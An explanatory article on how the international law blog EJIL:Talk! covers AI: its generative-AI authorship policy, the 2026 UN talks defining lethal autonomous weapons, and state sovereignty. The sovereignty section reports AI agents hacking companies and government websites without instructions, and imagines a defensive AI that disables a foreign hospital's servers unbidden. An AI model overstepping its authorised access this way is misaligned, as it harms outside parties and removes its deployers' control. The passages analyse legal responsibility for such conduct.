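# EJIL:Talk! on artificial intelligence and international law

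## What EJIL:Talk! is and how it covers AI

EJIL:Talk! is the blog of the *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL), which Oxford University Press publishes. International lawyers publish short, signed analyses there of legal events such as a judgment, a round of sanctions or a UN report, often within days or weeks. The blog was covering artificial intelligence by early 2024, and it published at least six posts on the subject in the second half of 2026, on topics from autonomous weapons to the use of AI in writing the blog's own posts.

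### The blog and its journal

The journal dates from 1989 and launched the blog on 9 December 2008. Dapo Akande, the blog's first editor, recalled in *EJIL:Talk! Is 10 Years Old* (2018) that hardly any journal then ran a scholarly blog, and that the founders called theirs an experiment. They wanted commentary to appear sooner, because a lawyer might wait many months, perhaps a year, for a journal to print any on a "recent" case. The original plan was for members of the journal's advisory board to take turns as host, for about six weeks each as Akande remembered it, but he was still with the blog ten years later.

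The founders also expected the blog to change the journal. In their opening statement, partly reproduced in Opinio Juris's *Welcome to the EJIL: Talk! Blog* (2008), they wrote that if the blog succeeded, the journal would increasingly prefer articles on fundamentals that people would still want to read four or five years later. Posts were to be "short, incisive, even well-researched pieces", as different from articles as articles are from books. EJIL's *Submitting Manuscripts* gives the length of an article as 10,000 to 15,000 words, and a typical post is a fraction of that. According to EJIL's *Information for Authors*, articles go through double-anonymised peer review, in which author and reviewer do not learn each other's names. The blog's own editors review posts.

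Most of the blog now depends on outside submissions. The editors wrote most of the posts in the early days, but by 2018, Akande reported, several submissions arrived almost every day, and he and his co-editors spent most of their time reviewing them. They rejected many for lack of space and worked with authors on those they kept. In May 2025 EJIL:Talk! announced four new editors: Julian Arato, Wanshu Cong, Miles Jackson and Justina Uriburu. They joined Nehal Bhuta, Devika Hovell and Marko Milanovic, who has written for the blog since its first month. Bhuta, Hovell and Milanovic also sat on the journal's executive board, under editor-in-chief Sarah Nouwen, according to EJIL's *Editorial Board* page that spring. EJIL describes the journal, the blog, a podcast (EJIL: The Podcast!) and a video series (EJIL: Live!) as "an ecosystem".

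The editors' choices are sometimes controversial. In August 2023 they ran three posts on how to identify customary rules of war as part of a symposium, the blog's term for a group of posts on one theme. The symposium grew out of a panel at a conference of the Israeli military's legal branch, and two of the military's legal advisers wrote one of the posts. According to Völkerrechtsblog, another international law blog, the editorial board then received a joint open letter, which it published about a month later.

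### How AI appears there

Most of EJIL:Talk!'s AI coverage is guest analysis, which the editors file under the category page *Artificial Intelligence*. Five posts from the second half of 2026 show the range of topics. Two cover the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the geography of AI and international law. In the other three, Aurel Sari examines what UN experts mean by a lethal autonomous weapon system, Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses AI and the duty to respect state sovereignty, and Niccolò Ridi looks at AI-written text on international law blogs.

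AI also appears in the notices. The *Announcements* post of 23 August 2026 carried a call for papers headed "Rights in the AI Race", and the 6 September post advertised a conference on new technologies and international legal accountability. These notices contain no legal argument, but they give a sense of the topics the field is organising around.

Sebastian von Massow sums up recent posts roughly every two weeks. His reviews are a useful index, but they include his own opinions, so the original posts are a better source for what they argue. In *Two Weeks in Review: 5–16 October 2026*, for example, he called the UN Dialogue an "important if imperfect institutional forum" and found the attempts to regulate autonomous weapons ambiguous and unsatisfying.

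The journal moves more slowly than the blog. Mary Guest's preview of the next issue, *New Issue of EJIL (Vol. 37 (2026) No. 2)* (2026), listed no titles that mentioned AI. The closest was an article by Kubo Mačák on how states' published positions on cyber activities shape international law. One issue is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the division of labour the founders intended between the two.

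Some of the earlier AI posts differ from those of 2026 in treating AI mainly as a tool for lawyers. Sari and van Benthem, by contrast, write about AI as something that states deploy and that the law has to constrain. In one of the earlier posts, Tetyana Krupiy discussed the role AI could play in evaluating whether military operations comply with the law of armed conflict. She opened with the Russian strikes on Kyiv and Kharkiv of 23 January 2024, in which Russia fired 41 missiles and air defences shot down 21. Another post dealt with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes and similar offences. According to an extract on Practice Source, the models already offer "immense benefits" to lawyers but also bring security risks that nobody has fully mapped. A data breach in a war crimes case could let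 someone identify and target victims or witnesses.

### The legal ideas behind the posts

EJIL:Talk! contributors write for other international lawyers and seldom define their terms. Six of those terms matter for nearly everything they say about AI.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A treaty is a written agreement between states, and it binds only the states that have joined it.

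Customary law arises, without states having to sign anything, when they generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. For a technology only a few years old, there may not be much state practice to cite.

Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that guide states without legally binding them. Similarly, a colleague who ignores an office etiquette guide will hear complaints, but nobody can sue him over it.

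International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how armed conflict is fought, including whom and what the parties may attack. It applies to both sides, regardless of who started the war. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

State responsibility is the law on when a state must answer for a breach. The conduct must violate an obligation the state owes and count legally as the state's own, as a soldier's or a ministry's conduct normally does. Similarly, a delivery company may have to pay if its courier hits a parked car on his rounds, but not if he does so on holiday.

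Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent or control harm, not to guarantee a result. A dog owner who keeps the gate shut and the fence repaired has met this duty even if a storm knocks the fence down and the dog gets out. An owner who knew about a hole in the fence and didn't fix it may be held responsible if the dog gets out and bites someone.

Cedric Pfeiler's post on autonomous ships, which von Massow summarised in *Two(ish) Weeks in Review* (2026), combines three of these ideas. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has issued safety codes for such ships, which are soft law because they are non-mandatory. Article 94 of a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, obliges the state where a ship is registered to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over it. Pfeiler treats this as a due diligence obligation and asks what a state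 must do to meet it when the ship is autonomous.

Pfeiler argues that to monitor an autonomous ship and enforce rules against its operator, the state of registration needs reliable access to the ship's operational records, which may be stored on a server in another country. A contract with the operator cannot guarantee that access, because private parties cannot contract out of foreign data laws such as the EU's data protection regulation or China's limits on cross-border transfers. He concludes that the state of registration must make arrangements with the states that control the servers. If he is right, a state that cannot get the records fails to meet its treaty obligations, regardless of the voluntary codes.

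### What a post is worth as a source

Pfeiler's conclusion is not binding, because a blog post is not a ruling. It is also not a statement by a state, so it does not add to the practice from which customary law develops. The same is true of posts by government lawyers, like the Israeli one of 2023, unless their government adopts the text as its position. Under Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, judges may use the teachings of the most highly qualified writers as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law, but a blog post is at best a modest example of such teachings.

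The blog can still reach people who make or apply the law. Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, an international judge and former member of the International Law Commission, commented under Akande's anniversary post that some members of the Commission and several UN lawyers followed the blog. The Commission is the UN body that works on codifying international law.

A post gives readers an early, signed opinion from someone who usually knows the field. An author who comments on a UN report a few weeks after its adoption cannot know how states will read it. Many authors are also arguing for an outcome and may present a contested rule as more settled than it is. The text of a treaty or report is a better source for what it provides, but a post is good evidence of how one specialist understands it and which points specialists dispute.

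Scholars once distrusted academic blogging because it was fast. In *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, Jean d'Aspremont (2026) recalls half-ironically calling blogging on EJIL:Talk! a "hazardous tool" fifteen years earlier, when serious academics supposedly did not do it. Nobody minds blogging today, and he thinks academia is making the same mistake with generative AI.

### The 2026 policy on generative AI

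EJIL introduced its first policy on generative AI in July 2026, with an editorial comment by Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel. In *Can We See Generative AI in International Law Blogging?*, Ridi describes the policy as "ecosystem-wide", meaning that it covers blog posts as well as articles.

Akira Kato describes the policy on generative AI in *Generating the New World* (2026), a critical post on the blog. The policy starts from the principle that generative AI may complement human intelligence in scholarly production but should not replace it. It therefore requires that a submission contain a significant intellectual contribution, and that the named authors' intellectual contribution clearly outweigh the AI's. The test for the second requirement is whether a person who had done what the AI did would deserve credit as a co-author. If so, the submission fails. Editors are to interpret all this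 in light of best practice on authorship among legal academics.

Using a chatbot to correct grammar would easily pass, since proofreaders are not credited as co-authors. An author who had a model devise the central argument and then polished the prose would presumably fail. The difficult cases lie in between, such as when a model finds the relevant judgments, sorts them and proposes the distinction the piece relies on.

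According to Kato, most other leading journals in the field require authors to disclose any use of AI beyond minor help such as language checking, hold them responsible for the whole text and refuse to list an AI as an author. EJIL goes further by weighing human against machine contributions, an approach Kato considers restrictive.

Ridi is friendlier to the policy, calling it "carefully worded and wisely narrow". He sets aside its treatment of plagiarism and accuracy as topics that merit their own discussion. According to Kato, his post is primarily about enforcement. The rule is hard to enforce because it depends on how a text was produced, and an editor normally sees only the text. The blog's editors also have little time to investigate, since new submissions arrive daily and the blog has a reputation for quick comment to maintain.

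Kato objects to the reasoning behind the policy. He doubts that existing practice is clear enough about when a human research assistant deserves co-authorship and when an acknowledgement is enough, so he thinks it cannot serve as a standard for machines. Even collecting the literature requires judging what is relevant. Joseph Weiler, the journal's former editor-in-chief, has advised scholars to discuss co-authorship with their assistants from the outset, which suggests to Kato that someone who took no part in the research is badly placed to decide the question afterwards. He also notes that the policy refers to authors' "intellectual" contribution but only to the AI's "contribution", which he sees as fitting poorly with an analogy between the two. He worries that if other journals copy a prominent one, an unclear threshold combined with severe sanctions could hold back changes that scholarship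 needs to make.

D'Aspremont rejects the premise. He thinks the suspicion of machines protects a romantic idea of the sovereign author who writes alone, and that scholarly writing was never that unmediated. He is not enthusiastic about the technology, but he thinks academics who want to resist it would have a stronger case if they cited its environmental impact or the concentration of capital behind it.

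Kato makes a good point about vagueness, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Journals have long had vague rules on human co-authorship, and a vague rule can still catch the clear cases. D'Aspremont may well be right about the myth of the lone author, but a blog has a more practical reason to care who did the thinking. Its posts don't go through anonymous peer review and appear before anyone can see how events turn out, so readers rely heavily on the named author's judgement.

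## What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, and the UN talks on regulating them

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, broadly, a weapon system that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. States disagree on a more precise definition. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a written description. On 13 October Aurel Sari argued on EJIL:Talk!, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), that the description is a mixed success because it leaves open key questions that will probably come back in any negotiation. In November the states concerned met to decide whether to negotiate.

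### How the experts arrived at a text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. States add protocols to it, each on one type of weapon. In 1995 they adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, which lawyers often cite as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

CCW states held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2023 they gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could become part of a treaty or a non-binding declaration. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft known as the rolling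 text. Delegations spent 30 days in formal meetings on the task between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under the report, people must keep autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They cannot transfer responsibility to the machine.

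Reaching consensus required major concessions. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the text had lost important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, Türkiye had stated for the record that it does not interpret the references to control and human judgement as a new legal standard, or as a demand for constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

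### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November and ran past its last scheduled day into the early hours of the 21st. States instructed the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal nature open and did not agree to negotiate a binding one.

The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), gives details from the adopted final document. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to autonomous weapons, and how to implement them. The group will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. In 2028 the group must report back and recommend what legal nature and form the instrument should have, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference also endorsed the elements from the September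 report. The group's first session under the new mandate starts on 1 March 2027.

The result lies between the proposals that states had brought with them:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
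| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Magnus Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. the first had been replaced with "elaborate" and the second removed.

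The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ministry has a point, since the group will now draft an instrument instead of listing what one might contain. But the dispute over the word "negotiate" may matter less than the consensus rule, which also applies to the 2028 recommendation. Two weeks before the conference, the United States argued in writing for a non-binding document, and under that rule it can block any other recommendation.

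Wide support has not been enough to produce a treaty. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW states to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

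### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 of the September report describes an autonomous weapon, beginning with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". This wording is new. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 had "a functionally integrated combination", and a draft of June 2026 still contained "functionally integrated".

Sari thinks the change widens the description, because things can "operate together" with a much looser connection than functional integration required. He understands functional integration as a test of necessity, under which a sensor or computer belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A launcher would pass, because a missile cannot fire without one and engineers normally design launchers for that purpose.

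In den Bosch had already told delegations on 31 August that the new formula "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms they might understand differently. Sari considers this open to question. The explanation does seem to contradict itself, because if delegations understood "functionally integrated" in different ways, the new words had no single meaning to convey. Still, the Chair's statement is evidence of what the group thought it was doing, and a state that prefers the narrow reading can cite it.

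The combination must also be one that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Sari argues that, read literally, this could cover individual parts of a network merely because they can contribute to those steps. Grammatically, however, the combination has to be capable, so a lone sensor is not an autonomous weapon. It may still count as a component of one, which is enough for the consequences that concern him. The December draft already included a capability test, covering systems that "can identify, select, and engage" a target. Most of the widening therefore seems to come from pairing that test with a looser idea of what belongs to the system.

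Hours before the adoption, the Chair recorded the group's understanding that the purpose a system was designed for and its primary function are irrelevant to whether it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", he told delegates, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered proposals to narrow the definition using those two criteria but had not adopted them.

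The engagement must also happen "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A sub-paragraph excludes weapons where the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the timing. According to In den Bosch, a particular formation that personnel have identified is a specific group, but the exclusion does not apply if they give the system a class of targets and it works out which objects within that class to attack.

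### What this means for Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Sari points out that equipment which is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might now count as a component of a weapon system, only because it may feed into a targeting cycle that includes an autonomous weapon. States could then have to review it. He finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

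A network would be harder for lawyers to review than a missile because it would be less clear what they were reviewing. They would have to choose which of many possible combinations to test, and decide whether a new satellite feed makes the whole network a new weapon.

The burden may be lighter than expected. In den Bosch called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", and an expert report cannot amend Article 36, so a state may go on using its own definition of a weapon. Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, said that each state conducts the reviews in the report according to its own obligations. Still, government lawyers who need a definition will find few others backed by a consensus that included Russia and the United States.

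### Four hard cases

Sari's first example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station fell outside the description in the older drafts. Under the final text, the station and the battery might well be "operating together", but if the Chair is right that nothing has changed, the station is still outside. The question arises only if the battery is itself autonomous, because if a crew picks every target, there is no autonomous weapon for the station to be part of.

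Sari's other example is a network of sensors, "deciders" and weapons. A drone might spot a vehicle, a server might classify it as a tank, and a launcher many kilometres away might fire. An hour later, a ground radar might spot the target and a different launcher might fire. For Sari, the combination that qualifies as an autonomous weapon is therefore not fixed and cannot necessarily be determined in advance. The older wording might have worked even less well. In a network with plenty of spare sensors, no single sensor is necessary, so a strict necessity test could exclude each of them in turn, even though the network needs at least one to find a target. Sari accepts that a wide approach is not necessarily a flaw, and for networks it looks like an improvement on the older wording.

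Two more cases, not taken from his post, show how the rest of paragraph 25 applies. In one, software recommends targets and a human approves them. The US military's Maven system works roughly this way. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (JURIST, 2026) reports that an executive at Palantir, which built Maven, has called it "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. If an officer examines each recommendation and decides when to strike, the tool falls outside paragraph 25, because a person has intervened and chosen the target and the time.

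It is less clear what happens if the officer approves forty recommendations in a few minutes. The wording requires an intervention but does not specify how much thought must go into it, so a hurried click may be enough to keep the tool from counting as an autonomous weapon. The report's measures against automation bias, which are aimed at this behaviour, would then not apply, because they cover only autonomous weapons. But if the software can pass targets straight to a weapon once someone turns off the approval step, the two together arguably meet the capability test even while the step is on, because they are capable of attacking without a human. On the Chair's reading, the system is also an autonomous weapon if the officer approves a category of target, such as "any armoured vehicle in this valley".

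The last case is a system aimed only at equipment. Militaries already use autonomous systems against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The word "lethal" excludes far fewer of these systems than it appears to, because warships have crews, people often operate radars from nearby, and most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can kill its driver. Since the Chair's understanding is that purpose doesn't matter and that capability governs the manner of engagement too, a radar-hunting drone that can kill the operators is covered. An interceptor that only ever hits uncrewed missiles over open sea probably is not.

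### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States argued in its November paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It added that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification.

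The legal argument is that IHL regulates attacks whatever the weapon, and that states and people keep their duties under it when they use a machine. On this view, using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already unlawful, so a treaty would either repeat this or ban weapons that could comply. Both governments add that autonomous weapons may reduce harm to civilians. Some scholars share at least part of this view. Valentin Jeutner argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons comprehensively, in a chapter whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Tim McFarland, whom JURIST quotes, notes that no rule of IHL seems to preclude "a degree of reliance on machines".

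The rule against excessive harm to civilians clearly applies to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't specify how much a commander may leave unknown. If a drone picks its own target an hour after launch, the commander applies the rule before anyone knows what the target will be or who will be standing next to it. Craig Martin, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (2025), complains that scholars have paid too little attention to why and how international humanitarian law itself might need to adapt. Austria worries that states will fill the gap separately, with "a myriad of national approaches". States have adopted a specific ban despite existing general rules before, when they banned blinding lasers.

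### The case for prohibitions and restrictions

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and those that target people, and restricts all others. The two bans rest on separate arguments.

The first follows from existing law, which requires attackers to be able to limit the effects of their weapons. They cannot limit effects they cannot foresee. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep a draft paragraph prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. By November it was reporting that the final text left out a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support, and that the group had only confirmed general principles.

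The second ban rests on the ethical premise stated in the title of a post on the organisation's blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). Making the weapons more accurate would not answer this objection, and someone who rejects the premise has little reason to single out weapons aimed at people. Human Rights Watch argues more practically in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that delay would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology.

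The most serious objection is that the treaty would not cover the armies that matter most, because it would bind only the states that join, and the United States and Russia oppose one. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argues that Japan could end up bound while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. Løvold, by contrast, thinks the veto means that states serious about the problem must now work outside the CCW. A treaty agreed that way could still give its members a common position and affect what they buy, sell and allow their allies to do from their territory, but it would do little to protect civilians from attack by states that had not joined.

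Sari's analysis raises a further difficulty for the drafters, because a ban needs a clearer boundary than a discussion paper does. If nobody can tell in advance which parts of a network form an autonomous weapon, states will struggle to know what they have given up. The ICRC's approach partly avoids this problem because its two bans depend more on predictability and the target than on where the system ends.

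### When no human intends the strike

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks the debate about human control neglects what happens when there is none. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), he describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. He also cites an attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules"* (2026), a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip carried out that attack.

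He argues that international law governs human decisions, whereas machine learning systems adapt to their surroundings in ways that are often opaque to people. Such a system may carry out a strike that no human chose. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so there may be nobody to convict. He therefore wants rules that go beyond individual human intent, and believes that current proposals, including the GGE's, fail to provide them.

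The Bakhmut example is a poor fit for this. He quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Whoever launches a weapon with that knowledge has made a decision, and if civilians had been in the area, it would have been easy to identify a person to blame under the law. A state can also be responsible without anyone being criminally guilty.

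A smaller gap remains. Soldiers might test the system properly and choose an area they have good reason to think is empty of civilians, yet the drone attacks a farmer. No one intended this, and if the soldiers took every feasible precaution, the state may not have breached IHL. The same gap exists when a conventional missile's guidance fails, but it would matter more if armies launched thousands of weapons that choose their own targets. States could close it by making the launching state pay regardless of fault, a rule they already accept for damage that their space objects cause on the ground.

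## State sovereignty when AI systems act across borders

State sovereignty is a state's authority over its territory and governmental functions. Many governments hold that states have a legal obligation to respect one another's sovereignty, and that a state can breach this obligation by hacking into computers in another. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, published on EJIL:Talk! on 2 October 2026, Tsvetelina van Benthem asks how the obligation applies to AI systems that a foreign state might attack, and to AI systems that might interfere with a foreign state without anyone wanting them to.

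### What the obligation requires

Van Benthem takes two ways to violate sovereignty from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 book in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. A state can infringe another state's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or usurp that state's inherently governmental functions. The manual is not binding, but according to *Sovereignty*, a page of government statements collected by the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed its view of what counts as a violation.

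Whether an operation violates territorial integrity depends on its effects inside the other state. Michael Schmitt, the manual's editor, explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (2020) that physical damage is a violation unless it is trivial, and that on the prevailing view so is a permanent loss of function. A 2012 operation against the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives, which would be a violation if a state was responsible. States disagree about less severe effects. Canada thinks that making someone reboot a computer or reinstall its operating system is probably not a violation. France treats any cyberattack by a state on French systems as a violation, and the African Union regards any unauthorised access by a state as unlawful, as quoted in *The African Union (Rightly)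 Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024).

Inherently governmental functions are those that only a state may perform or authorise, such as collecting taxes, running elections and enforcing the law. According to Schmitt, interfering with or usurping these functions can violate sovereignty even if it causes no damage. Manipulating police communications so that patrol cars cannot reach their dispatchers, an example Norway gives, is interference. A state usurps a function when it does the other state's job itself, for instance by sending police software into foreign computers to gather evidence without consent.

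The United Kingdom disputes that the obligation exists in this form. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that international law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty by cyber means, beyond the ban on intervention. The government repeated this position in 2021 and 2022. Intervention is a narrower wrong because it requires one state to coerce another on matters that the coerced state may decide freely. Israel declined in 2020 to take a definitive position. Van Benthem notes the debate and assumes the obligation exists.

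Her assumption is reasonable. Schmitt found in 2020 that no other state had publicly adopted the British position, and the African Union calls the obligation "a primary rule that is firmly established", in a passage quoted by another EJIL:Talk! post. There is less evidence about the details of the rule. Only 37 states have published positions on international law in cyberspace, as Khotcholava (2026) notes in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, and Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports a study that found the legal value of such statements uncertain. States also have mixed motives, because a strict rule protects their own networks but limits what their hackers may do abroad. Kurosaki (2026) describes this trade-off in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*.

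### Data centres as critical infrastructure

The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024 and plans to designate them as essential services too. In domestic law, such designations require operators to reduce risks and report certain events to the authorities. Van Benthem suggests that the designations may also affect how the obligation to respect sovereignty applies between states.

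Governments give the label "critical infrastructure" some weight in their published positions, but not much. Germany says that harm to critical infrastructure may indicate a violation of territorial sovereignty but cannot be one in itself, partly because states have no uniform definition of the term. Japan goes a little further and says that damaging such infrastructure or making it lose functionality may violate sovereignty "at any rate", even where it is not unlawful intervention. Germany's caution makes sense, because if harming anything with the label automatically violated sovereignty, a government could expand every other state's obligations by adding to its own list.

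The designation changes little on the territorial ground, because private computers are already protected. Ireland, for example, includes infrastructure "whether or not in state ownership or control". On the governmental ground, the building's use matters more than its designation. Canada's list of protected functions includes health care, tax collection and national defence, along with "the services on which these depend". If a tax authority relies on an AI model to check returns, a foreign state that disables the data centre running the model could interfere with tax collection, whether or not the building was designated. A data centre that only renders films would not qualify on this ground, even if it was designated.

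The designation is therefore mainly useful as evidence. It gives other states advance notice that a country relies on its data centres, so an attacker would find it harder to claim that it expected only minor effects.

Sovereignty helps a government less if it rents its AI from a data centre abroad. Schmitt describes an operation against Estonian government data stored in Luxembourg and finds the law unsettled on whether it would violate Estonia's sovereignty. If the United Kingdom keeps to its stated position, it cannot complain of a violation of sovereignty when a foreign state disables a British data centre, and would have to prove coercion or a breach of some other rule.

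### The incidents of 2026

Van Benthem also asks whether a state can violate sovereignty through an AI system when it did not want to cause harm, did not know what the system was doing and perhaps could not have predicted it. She cites several events from 2026. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a developer of computational tools. It later emerged that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring. Anthropic, which had already acknowledged that its model Claude had hacked three companies, reported a fourth incident on 9 September, involving an early version of the model. Late that month, news organisations reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation.

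On the facts she gives, none of these events was a breach by a state. A private company's conduct counts as a state's own only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The United States is not responsible for OpenAI's agents merely because the company is American, even when the victim is a foreign government. Lawyers disagree about whether a private actor can violate sovereignty on its own.

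Van Benthem says the same about who was involved, but thinks similar incidents could soon affect relations between states. The incidents support her on the facts, since they show that AI agents can enter outside systems without being told to.

### A defensive system that acts unbidden

In van Benthem's example, a state uses an AI model to defend itself against external threats. The model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Suppose a model protecting a defence ministry's network traces an attack to servers in a neighbouring country and disables them, and a hospital there loses access to its patient records for two days.

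Schmitt wrote six years earlier that autonomous systems are "not independent actors in the legal system" and that humans decide to use them. If a military unit uses one, the operation is the state's, whether or not the unit foresaw the consequences. A private contractor would be a harder case. If the state had instructed it to guard the network, lawyers could argue about whether that instruction covered breaking into foreign servers.

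The type of defence also matters. Schmitt distinguishes passive measures, such as a firewall, from active ones, such as hacking back. Passive measures don't violate another state's territory because they work inside the defender's own systems. The system the ministry bought as a passive defence may have become an active one.

Whether intent is required depends on the rule. Genocide requires intent by definition. Schmitt thinks unlawful intervention requires it by implication, because a state must be trying to take a choice away from another state. He argues that the obligation to respect sovereignty does not require intent, so unintended effects breach it if they are serious enough. The ministry would then have violated its neighbour's sovereignty without intervening in its affairs.

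A state might still claim that it made an honest and reasonable mistake about what its system would do, an excuse that human rights law and IHL sometimes accept. Schmitt concedes that the law on sovereignty is unsettled but would reject the excuse, because accepting it would leave the victim to bear the harm with no right to reparation. He thinks that the less control a state has over the operation, the stronger the case for making it bear the risk. His argument is a good one, though it is partly about what the rule ought to be.

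### What states have said about intent

States have said little about intent, and their statements differ. Global Affairs Canada's *International Law applicable in cyberspace* is the clearest, including "both intended and unintended consequences" in the assessment of effects. Austria's position, quoted in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, makes a similar point with an example. A state spies on a foreign ministry's internal system, and the ministry has to shut the system down to clean it. Austria would call this a violation, even though the spies only wanted access.

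Iran, by contrast, refers to "any intentional use of cyber-force" that threatens national security. It adds in the next paragraph, without mentioning intention, that unlawful intrusion may also violate sovereignty. New Zealand lists "the objective of the activity" as a factor to consider, along with the scale of the effects and the nature of the target, so an innocent purpose might help a state without necessarily excusing it. Denmark emphasises the nature and effects of an operation and says that a violation does not require coercion. Norway looks at nature, scale and consequences. Both positions fit Schmitt's view, but a government that leaves intent off a list of factors has not necessarily rejected it.

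Even the Canadian and Austrian statements do not fully cover van Benthem's example. In the Austrian case, somebody decided to break into a foreign system and only the consequences went further than planned, whereas the ministry in van Benthem's example never decided to break into any system. It could argue that it only ran security software at home, and that states have not yet agreed to accept responsibility for an operation nobody ordered.

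Schmitt would presumably reply that deciding to use the system is enough. His position seems stronger, partly because a victim can rarely check whether a human gave the order. If intent were required, any state could blame its software.

The ministry might do better to argue about the size of the effects. Canada and New Zealand both leave room for defensive measures against malicious hackers if the effects are small. If the system had only forced the neighbour to restart a few servers, Canada would probably see no violation, but the African Union's wording would still cover the unauthorised access. The loss of hospital records is different, because Canada gives almost exactly this as an example of a violation when it puts patients at risk.

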